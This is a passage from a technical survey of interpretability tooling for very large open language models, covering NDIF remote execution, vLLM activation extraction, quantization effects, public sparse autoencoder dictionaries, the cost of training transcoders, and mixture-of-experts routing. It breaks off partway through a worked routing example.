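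### What the benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on batches of 32 prompts, either loading the model on their own GPUs or sending the job to NDIF. With Llama 3.1 70B, loading took 43.6 seconds locally and setting up the remote connection took 0.7. The patching itself took 2.0 seconds locally and 2.4 remotely. At these speeds, running the model locally is faster overall after about 114 batches. The comparison hardly matters to researchers whose GPUs can't hold the model.

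They also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a model and pass activations between their machines. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference. NDIF was much faster for patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back. For Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's activations for 32 prompts of 20 tokens come to about 21 MB. Sending them over the 60 MB-per-second network used in the test would add about 0.35 seconds in each direction for every layer the experiment changes.

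In a separate test with up to 100 simulated users, each requesting one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the median wait rose roughly linearly with the number of users because NDIF ran the requests one after another. None of the published timings covers a model above 70 billion parameters. The paper includes sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B, but the code is a sketch and sets the probe's input width to 4,096, while the model's activations have 16,384 entries.

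### Which large models NDIF hosts

In December 2024 NDIF started a pilot programme that offered researchers free access to Llama 3.1 405B in return for testing the system, with applications open until the end of the month. In October 2025 it launched a public beta of Workbench, a website for exploring the 405B model without writing code. That autumn it also piloted loading other models on request.

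A June 2026 copy of NDIF's front page labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 "warm". The labels probably mean that the smaller models are always in memory and the larger ones load on request. The hardware would explain this. NDIF has one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four 48 GB A40s each. The H200 server could hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or R1 at 8 bits, but not both, since together they need 1,481 GB. A user of either model may therefore have to wait for it to load.

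The name "DeepSeek R1" needs checking here too. NDIF announced in February 2025 that it was hosting "DeepSeek R1 8B and 70B", but these were the distilled Llama models. Its *Get Started* page still says only that it hosts "DeepSeek-R1 models". The June 2026 page gives the full model's Hugging Face name, `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`, and features no Kimi model. K2 would barely fit on the H200 server, and K3 wouldn't fit even at 4 bits.

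### Getting activations out of fast servers

Most companies and many researchers who run open models use vLLM, free software that generates text quickly by processing many requests in each pass through the model. This speed matters for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens per question. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) points out that standard vLLM gives users little control over a model's internal states. Researchers used to generate text with vLLM and then load the model again in slower software to examine it.

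*vLLM-Lens*, an add-on published by the UK AI Security Institute, removes that second step. A user adds an option to an ordinary request to return the residual stream at certain layers or to add a steering vector. vLLM mixes tokens from different users, so the add-on looks up which tokens belong to each request and changes or copies only those tokens' activations. It moves the copied activations to the server's main memory and returns them with the finished text. One user can therefore steer the model while another in the same batch only reads its activations.

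Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with several very large models. On four machines with four H100s each, DeepSeek V3.2 took 3 minutes 22 seconds and Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter successor to K2, took 4 minutes 26 seconds. GLM 5, with 745 billion parameters, took 5 minutes 43 seconds on five machines. Once the model was loaded, the Kimi run used about 1.2 GPU-hours, which would cost less than four dollars at the rental price above.

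The speed comparisons with other tools are less certain, partly because the developers tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster they used for the test. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard Transformers library, 11 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM version and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. But an unreleased NNsight update that the developers also tested matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

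vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. A researcher who wants attention patterns or the output of a single expert has to add code or use another tool. The package page for *vLLM-lens* itself recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility. Ko and Chen's vLLM Hook, from IBM, is one alternative. Its users choose the internal states they want in a configuration file, and its applications include spotting adversarial prompts from attention patterns. NNsight has also supported vLLM across several GPUs since version 0.5.13.

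vLLM has had its own way of saving activations since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the developers built it mainly for speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a large model by letting a small one guess its next tokens. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a competing tool, says that the documented version saves activations for the prompt only, not for the text the model goes on to write. That would leave out the reasoning in a model like R1. There is a simple way round this: generate the answer, then submit the prompt and answer together as a new prompt. The model computes the same activations as before, apart from small rounding differences, provided that nobody was steering it during generation.

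### Forward passes and gradients

These servers run only forward passes, which are enough for much interpretability research, including recording activations, applying the logit lens, steering, activation patching and reading an existing feature dictionary. Training a probe also needs only forward passes through the large model, because the gradients are computed through the probe alone and the activations can be recorded once and reused. An experiment needs gradients through the large model when it uses them to choose which activations to swap, fine-tune the model or optimise a steering vector for a chosen effect.

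Choosing swaps this way saves a great deal of time. Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers and tokens matter for the Louvre answer. Patching each combination separately in a ten-token prompt takes 126 × 10 = 1,260 runs of Llama 3.1 405B. Attribution patching estimates all of them from a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. If $h$ is the activation in the original run, $h'$ the activation from the other prompt, and $m$ the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the estimated effect of the swap is

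$$\Delta m \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}.$$

In an early version of the NNsight paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both methods on 32 prompts with Llama 3 70B. One of the libraries they tested took 2.3 seconds to patch a single MLP layer and 5.1 seconds to estimate the effect of all the MLP layers by attribution patching. At that rate, patching all 80 layers one at a time would have taken about three minutes. The attribution patching formula assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation moves from $h$ to $h'$. This is often untrue when $h$ and $h'$ are far apart, so researchers should confirm the most promising results with real patches.

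NNsight can compute gradients on a researcher's own GPUs or on NDIF. A sensible plan for a 405B model is to use NDIF for a few gradient runs to find the important layers, then a fast server for the many forward passes that follow.

### Quantization as a confound

Because 8-bit weights halve the memory needed, many groups without two servers will run Llama 3.1 405B that way, as did one replication of an Anthropic experiment covered in a later section. They are then studying a slightly different model from the one Meta trained. The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a fixed set of evenly spaced values. If the weights lie between $-a$ and $a$, the steps are about $2a/255$ with 8 bits and $2a/15$ with 4 bits, which is 17 times as coarse. Each layer adds a small error to the residual stream, and later layers take that error as part of their input.

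The best evidence on the effects of quantization concerns what models output. In 2024, Kurtic and colleagues tested quantized versions of Llama 3.1, including the 405B model. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy on benchmarks, and an 8-bit integer format lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. These results suggest that the model keeps most of its ability but, like benchmark comparisons between open and closed models, they provide little evidence about its internals.

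Rounding can distort activations badly in one known way. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that a few entries of each activation vector are far larger than the rest in models with more than about 7 billion parameters. If the software rounds activations as well as weights, those few entries widen the range it has to cover, so the steps become coarse and most of the other entries lose their detail. Their method, LLM.int8(), keeps the outliers at 16 bits and rounds everything else to 8. Because "8-bit" can describe quite different procedures, a paper should name the one it used.

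Quantization affects some findings more than others. A steering direction computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts is protected, because any error that quantization adds equally to both sets cancels out, and random errors shrink as the number of prompts grows. A probe trained at 16 bits and used at 8 lacks this protection, since a constant shift in the activations can push many examples across its threshold. The same is true of a feature dictionary trained at one precision and applied at another. Quantization noise could also hide weak effects.

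DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 were published in 8-bit precision, so converting their weights to 16 bits adds no information. Quantization is a confound for those models only if someone reduces the precision further. Moonshot accounted for 4-bit precision when training K2 Thinking, so the 4-bit model is the original. Developers of closed models don't say what precision they use to serve them, so a 16-bit stand-in isn't necessarily a closer match to Claude or GPT than an 8-bit one.

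The best check is to repeat the experiment on a smaller model from the same family at both precisions. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 GB at 16 bits and fits on one GPU, but it is close to the size at which the outliers become severe, so the 70B model, which needs 140 GB, is a better test. The researcher runs the same prompts through both versions and computes the relative difference at each layer,

$$e_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{(8)} - h_\ell^{(16)} \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{(16)} \rVert}.$$

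The few outlier entries can dominate this number and make the two versions look more alike than they are, so it helps to recompute it without them. It is more important to check whether the finding itself holds in both versions. If steering the 16-bit model raises some behaviour from 10% to 40% of answers, steering the 8-bit model at the same strength should produce a similar rise. Probes trained on one version should keep their accuracy when tested on the other.

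A clean result at 70 billion parameters can't rule out a problem at 405 billion. A researcher with a small budget can also test the 405B model directly by renting two servers for an hour, running a few dozen prompts through the 16-bit version, and saving the activations at the relevant layers to compare with those from the 8-bit version. At the price above, this costs about 50 dollars, not counting the time to download the weights.

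## Obtaining a feature dictionary: released sets and the cost of training one

A feature dictionary helps researchers interpret the activations they record from a model, and it helps most when they have no particular concept to probe for. Among models with more than 100 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-R1 seems to have public dictionaries, and they cover a single layer. For any other model of that size, researchers would have to train a dictionary first.

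### How an SAE learns a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, with $d$ numbers, and $z$ holds the strengths of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually several times larger than $d$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

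$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using too many features. In the original version, $\sigma$ removes negative values and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. The researcher has to tune $\alpha$, and the penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active.

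The top-k variant avoids both problems. Its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. One of the SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 computes 28,672 strengths for every token and keeps 128. Other variants are more flexible. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

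Some features may never activate after training, which wastes part of the dictionary. To limit these dead features, Alibaba's Qwen team added an auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32 in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and reports that almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number of them.

### Judging a dictionary

Researchers measure sparsity by $L_0$, the average number of active features per token, and reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

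$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's paper on top-k SAEs, normalises its errors the same way. Using more features per token lowers the error but makes each token harder to interpret. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested released SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, an SAE with 38 active features per token left 23% of the variance unexplained, and one with 76 left 19%.

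Loss recovered tests whether the model still works with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{clean}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when every number in the activation is zero. Suppose these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss, which sounds excellent, but the model now gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Zeroing a whole layer's residual stream does so much damage that almost any working SAE gets a high score.

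Neither measure shows whether people can understand the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had a language model write an explanation for each feature, then tested each explanation against 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The explanations scored 0.72 out of 1 on average.

Very large activations can distort training and evaluation. The Qwen team excluded them from training because they destabilised it, and found them most often at the first token of a text. The team didn't specify the exact threshold for exclusion, which makes its SAEs harder to evaluate independently. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, also found unusually strong activations in R1 towards the end of the stock phrase that opens most of the model's reasoning. A filter that removes only the first token would miss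 those.

Activations also need the right scaling before they go into an SAE. OpenAI scaled every activation to length 1, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divided activations by their average length. Anyone using a released SAE needs to apply the same scaling as its developers, and can check the setup by computing the FVU on a few thousand tokens. A value near or above 1 probably means that the scaling, the layer or the model version is wrong.

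### The public dictionaries

Goodfire has released the only dictionaries for a model above 100 billion parameters. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs trained on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, one with Goodfire's own set of reasoning text and the other with OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. The mathematics SAE has an expansion factor of 4, according to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. This means it has four features for every number in the activation, or 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 features. According to the model card, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, the first version of the "logic" SAE, apparently the general reasoning one, was wrong and a correct one replaced it on 17 April 2025.

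Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an average of 121 active features per token for the 70B model and 91 for the 8B model. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the 8B dictionary has 65,536 features. The file size of Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* implies the same number for the 70B model, since two 8,192 × 65,536 matrices of 32-bit numbers take up 4.3 GB.

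Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope cover smaller models more thoroughly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with Llama Scope, an older set for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope have transcoders as well as dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, while Qwen-Scope has dictionaries only for the residual stream. One of the newest sets, the community-made *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers.

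| Model | Total parameters | Layers covered | Features per dictionary | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general reasoning | 671B | 37 only, of 61 | — | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 671B | 37 only, of 61 | 28,672 | Goodfire |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70B | 50 only, of 80 | 65,536 | Goodfire |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base (MoE) | 35B | All 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | Qwen team |
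| Qwen3-30B-A3B base (MoE) | 30B | All 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 | Qwen team |
| Qwen3.5-27B instruct | 27B | All 64 | 81,920 | Qwen team |
| Four smaller Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models | 1.7B to 9B | All | 32,768 or 65,536 | Qwen team |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | All 64 | 40,960 | Community |
| Gemma 3 family | 270M to 27B | All | — | Google DeepMind |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 8B | All 32 | 32,768 or 131,072 | Fudan University |
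| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B | 19 only, of 32 | 65,536 | Goodfire |

A dash marks an unconfirmed value. The table leaves out several smaller sets, including some for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and one for Allen AI's Olmo 3 32B, whose training data is also public.

The R1 mathematics dictionary is small for such a large model. It has four features for each number in the activation, while Goodfire's Llama 8B dictionary has sixteen and the widest Qwen-Scope sets have 64. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. A small dictionary has to use one feature for several related concepts or leave out the rarer ones. The training text also limits what the R1 dictionaries can show. The mathematics dictionary probably covers equation solving well, but it may lack features for flattery or deception, which seldom come up in mathematical text. Goodfire's announcement gives no FVU or loss recovered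 for either R1 SAE, so users have to measure quality themselves.

No public feature dictionary seems to exist for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, any of the V4 models, Qwen3-235B or any Kimi model. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse dictionaries and their labels, had no SAE release for any of them in October 2026. It did list DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an MoE model with about 280 billion parameters. The public has a set of Jacobian lenses for that model, which use gradients to estimate the words that a middle layer is pushing the model towards. Their author fitted them on only 25 prompts, according to the *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* page on Hugging Face. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has similar lenses for Qwen3.5-122B. A lens needs far less data than a dictionary, but it doesn't produce a list of features.

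The R1 dictionaries are easier to use than the model's size suggests. The mathematics SAE has about 411 million parameters and fits on a laptop. A researcher can get the layer-37 activations for a few hundred prompts from NDIF, which listed the full R1 in June 2026, and apply the SAE locally. Goodfire has also published databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly, so a researcher can look up a feature's meaning without running R1. The hosted tools for the Llama SAEs are less dependable. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* carries a notice from February 2026 that the company has deprecated its SAE demo and API. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page, in a 2025 copy, let users browse the features but not run new text through the model.

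R1 and V3 come from the same base model, so their activations have the same width and may share many directions. Trying the R1 dictionary on V3 and measuring the FVU would be worthwhile, since a modest increase over the FVU on R1 would make the dictionary usable for both models. The test takes little compute and would also show how much the reasoning training changed layer 37.

### How Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

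The best public account of collecting SAE training data from a very large model is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. Collecting them would take almost a year at 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for unoptimised code.

Goodfire first separated reading text from writing it. When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it processes many tokens together because all of them are already available. Writing is much slower because the model has to finish each token before starting the next. Training an SAE requires only the activations, which the model can reproduce by reading finished text, so Goodfire could prepare all the text beforehand and run only prefill. The published figures exclude any time Kimi itself may have spent writing that text.

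Goodfire then modified SGLang, a fast open-source server similar to vLLM, to copy the residual stream just after the MLP adds its output. Kimi ran on eight GPUs, each with a slice of the weights. In the middle of a layer, each GPU has only part of the result, so getting a full vector there would mean gathering the parts. Once the MLP has added its output, the GPUs have already combined their results, so each holds the complete vector and one copy is enough.

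The next problem was getting the vectors off the GPU without slowing the model down. Goodfire did it in stages:

1. The server copies each vector into a reserved area of the GPU's own memory. This is fast, and the model can carry on with the next batch.
2. It adds a short record to a queue, with the location of the copy and the text it came from.
3. A separate program on the CPU waits until the copy is complete and then moves the vector to the server's main memory.
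4. Another program compresses the vectors and writes them to disk in large batches.

The model never has to wait for the disk, provided that the disk keeps up on average.

Finally, the software had to match each vector with its token. SGLang joins unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks, so the vectors from one document can arrive in several pieces mixed with other documents. The program that writes to disk separates them and works out each token's position in its original text. Without this step the SAE would still train, but nobody could look up which words activated a feature and label it.

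Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten servers finished in about six hours, and Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken almost a week on the same hardware. The company trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning during generation.

Goodfire does not appear to have released this SAE. In September 2026 it had six models on its Hugging Face page, none of them for Kimi. The company also didn't report the dictionary's layer, size or quality scores. Other researchers can copy the method but would have to train their own dictionary.

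### The cost of collecting activations

Ten servers with eight GPUs each, running for six hours, use 480 GPU-hours. Processing 3 billion tokens at 14,000 a second per server takes about 60 server-hours, or 476 GPU-hours, which is nearly the same. At three dollars a GPU-hour, the rental price used earlier, this costs about 1,400 dollars. The real cost may have been higher, because Kimi K2 Thinking nearly fills a server of 80 GB GPUs and Goodfire may have used larger ones, which cost more to rent.

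The storage needed, before compression, is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{layers} \times 2,$$

with two bytes for each number at 16 bits. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking this gives 43 TB, so Goodfire's 33 TB means that compression saved about a quarter. The table assumes the same saving for Llama 3.1 405B, whose activations are 2.3 times as wide.

| For 3 billion tokens | Kimi K2 Thinking | Llama 3.1 405B |
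|---|---|---|
| Width | 7,168 | 16,384 |
| Layers | 61 | 126 |
| One layer, uncompressed | 43 TB | 98 TB |
| One layer, compressed | 33 TB | 75 TB |
| All layers, compressed | 2,000 TB | 9,500 TB |
| GPU-hours | 480 | 2,000 to 6,000 |

The range for Llama's GPU-hours comes from two estimates. Llama uses 405 billion parameters for every token and Kimi uses 32 billion, so at the same GPU efficiency the Llama run would take about 13 times as long as Kimi's, or 6,000 GPU-hours. But Goodfire's servers did only about a tenth of the arithmetic that eight H100s can do at their peak, and dense models usually keep GPUs busier than MoE models do. At a third of the peak, the Llama run would take a little over 2,000 GPU-hours. The run would therefore cost between about $6,000 and $18,000.

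Collecting every layer at once takes little extra computation, because the model runs through all its layers anyway. Moving and storing the data is much harder. One layer of Kimi produces 0.2 GB a second on each server, and all 61 layers would produce 12 GB a second. Cloud storage often costs around 20 dollars per terabyte a month. At that rate, storage would cost 660 dollars a month for Goodfire's single layer, 40,000 for all 61 layers of Kimi and 190,000 for all the layers of Llama 3.1 405B.

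Training the SAE while the activations arrive, without saving them, avoids the storage cost, but every new setting then requires running the large model again. For one layer it's usually worth keeping the data, because the SAE takes little compute to train. A dictionary for Kimi with 16 features per number in the activation would have 1.6 billion parameters. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token, so a GPU that does 300 trillion operations a second could process all 3 billion tokens in about 27 hours.

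Activations from DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take more storage than the model's width suggests. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (EasyDeL)*, a converted version of the model, lists a width of 4,096 and four "hyper-connection streams", which means the model keeps four vectors for each token where most models keep one. Saving all four takes as much space per layer as saving activations from Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone training an SAE on V4-Flash would have to decide whether to use all four vectors together or some combination of them.

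### How many tokens a dictionary needs

Three billion tokens may be more than many projects need. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used 500 million for Llama 3.1 8B and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries of about 64,000 features on Qwen3-8B and got a loss recovered of 0.984 with 5 million randomly chosen tokens and 0.989 with 500 million. Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.852 and 0.866.

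More data even worsened feature absorption, which occurs when a specific feature stops a general one from activating where it should. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.974 and the one trained on 500 million scored 0.880.

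But averages across ordinary text are a poor guide to rare features. If a concept appears once in every 10 million tokens, a set of 5 million tokens will probably not contain it, while 500 million should contain about 50 examples and 3 billion about 300. A rough map of a layer can start with a small set, but finding signs that a model has recognised a safety test probably requires a large one, or a smaller one with many relevant examples added.

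That second approach can have side effects. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B-Scope trained each SAE on 50 million tokens of code and then on 60 million more. The earlier versions did better on the model's reasoning text than the final ones.

With 500 million tokens, a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would need 12.6 TB of storage and about $1,000 to $3,000 of computing to collect the activations. Many university groups could afford this, so cost probably doesn't explain why no public dictionary exists. The engineering described above is a likelier obstacle. Researchers may also see little point in building one when newer models are more capable.

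### What tracing a circuit would take

Suppose R1 reads the Louvre prompt and the layer-37 dictionary shows a feature for Paris at the last token. The researcher knows that the concept is present at that layer, but not which earlier features produced it or how later layers use it. This chain of causes is called a circuit, and it may run through dozens of layers. Adding an SAE for layer 36 wouldn't be enough to trace the circuit, because the MLP between the two layers is nonlinear and the effect of one feature on another can change from one input to the next.

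Transcoders get round this by replacing the MLP. An SAE rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict its output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature now reads one direction from the residual stream, $e$, and writes another, $d$. Because the residual stream is a sum, a feature's output stays there for later layers to read. At the same token, the contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is

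$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j),$$

if the model's rescaling steps stay fixed. For example, a landmark feature with strength 5 and $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.4$ adds 2 to the input of a Paris feature. If the Paris feature needs 1.5 to activate, the landmark feature is enough on its own. Links from one token to another need an extra factor for attention. The formula would need further changes for Kimi K3, which doesn't use a plain residual sum.

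This works only if the transcoders cover all the layers in between, because the chain can be lost at any layer they skip. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public sets for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model with public transcoders seems to be Gemma 3 27B, which is about a fifteenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

The transcoder that Neuronpedia hosts for one layer of Qwen3-4B has 163,840 features, or 64 for every number in the activation. With the same ratio, and ignoring the small $b$ terms, a full set has

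$$2 \times 64 \times d^2 \times \text{layers}$$

parameters. This comes to 400 billion for Kimi K2 and 4.3 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, about ten times as many as Llama itself has. Training the full Llama set on 3 billion tokens, at the speed assumed above, would take 72,000 GPU-hours and cost about 216,000 dollars. Kimi K2 would take 6,700 GPU-hours and cost about 20,000. Using 500 million tokens would cut both figures to a sixth, and R1's ratio of four features would cut them to a sixteenth, though probably with worse reconstructions.

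These figures leave out failed runs and the cost of labelling. The Llama set would have 132 million features, so labelling them all with a language model at a tenth of a cent each would cost another $132,000. Storing the activations for the full set would also be prohibitive, because a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP, so the developers would almost certainly have to train the transcoders as the model produces the activations.

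The resulting dictionary might not be good. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind found that transcoders damaged Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs with the same sparsity did. It suggested possible reasons, including a bug in its code and the model's gated MLPs, which Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi also use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so a researcher might learn much of the same by examining the model's own neurons, without paying for a dictionary.

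Some circuit-tracing work uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one. This shortens the chains of features, but Llama 3.1 405B would need 126 × 127 / 2 = 8,001 decoder matrices, compared with 126 for ordinary transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists public sets only for models of 1 and 2 billion parameters. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to divide the budget of active features between layers.

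A compromise that needs less compute is to train one SAE on activations from all the layers, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) did, mainly with the small Pythia models. The same feature then has the same number in every layer, so a researcher can see where it appears and disappears. This shows a concept's path through the model but not what each MLP does to it.

### Why two dictionaries for the same model disagree

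SAE training starts from random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different seeds often learn substantially different dictionaries, which we wouldn't expect if a model had one true list of features and SAEs could find it. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and matched each feature in one to its closest partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the directions are identical.

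Only 30% of the features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 32,000 features on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features had good explanations, so a single dictionary can easily miss concepts that people would recognise.

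Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Older SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than top-k SAEs did. These trends are discouraging for very large models, which need large dictionaries and are usually studied with top-k SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and used a smaller model and dictionary.

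The features that didn't come back were also less important. They activated on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features from different seeds also covered much the same region of the activation space, like two maps that divide the same territory along different borders. An individual feature may therefore be arbitrary even though the information in that region is real.

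The most important features in GPT-2 are reassuringly stable across seeds, but GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, and no one seems to have published a comparison of seeds for any model near the size of R1. Rare features matter more in safety research than their effect on average loss suggests. A feature for recognising a test might activate on very few tokens, and in GPT-2 the features that activated less often were the least likely to reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs can perform alike without learning the same features, so a good loss score is not enough to show that the features are stable.

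Using the same seed can also make dictionaries look misleadingly similar. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope. A study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 may therefore have found more agreement than it would have with independently seeded SAEs.

Anyone training a dictionary for a very large model should save the activations and use them to train at least two SAEs with different seeds, since the second adds little to the cost. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several GPT-2 SAEs and used the most stable features to initialize a new SAE, which reconstructed activations almost as well as the original SAEs. A researcher with only one released dictionary, such as the one for R1, can check an interesting feature with a probe trained on separate examples. Failing to find a feature is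 weak evidence that the model lacks it, because an SAE trained with another seed might have found it.

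## Working with mixture-of-experts layers

The R1 dictionaries take the residual stream as input. The feed-forward blocks that write to that stream are harder to study in DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Kimi K2 because most of them are MoE layers. Two tokens in the same sentence can pass through different parameters in these layers, while many interpretability methods assume that all tokens pass through the same ones.

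### One layer step by step

In DeepSeek-V3, the first three layers have an ordinary MLP and the other 58 have 256 routed experts each. Eight of those run for each token, along with a shared expert that always runs. In Kimi K2, 60 of the 61 layers have 384 routed experts each, and eight of them run for each token, plus a shared one. In both models, an expert is a small MLP that takes the token's 7,168 numbers as input, computes 2,048 neurons, and outputs 7,168 numbers.

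The router is a matrix with one row $r_i$ for each expert. For a token with vector $x$, expert $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The eight experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$ then run. The bias $b_i$ keeps the load even. As Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain, training raises it when an expert gets too few tokens and lowers it when the expert gets too many. It affects only which experts run. Their weights come from the scores alone,

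$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} s_j},$$

and the layer adds this to the residual stream:

$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} p_i\, E_i(x).$$

Both models also multiply the routed sum by a constant, which the formula leaves out.

A toy layer illustrates this. It represents each token with two numbers and runs two of its four routed experts per token. The token's vector is $x = (2, 1)$, all biases are zero, and each expert's output is constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

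| Expert | Router row | $r_i \cdot x$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | (−1, 0) |

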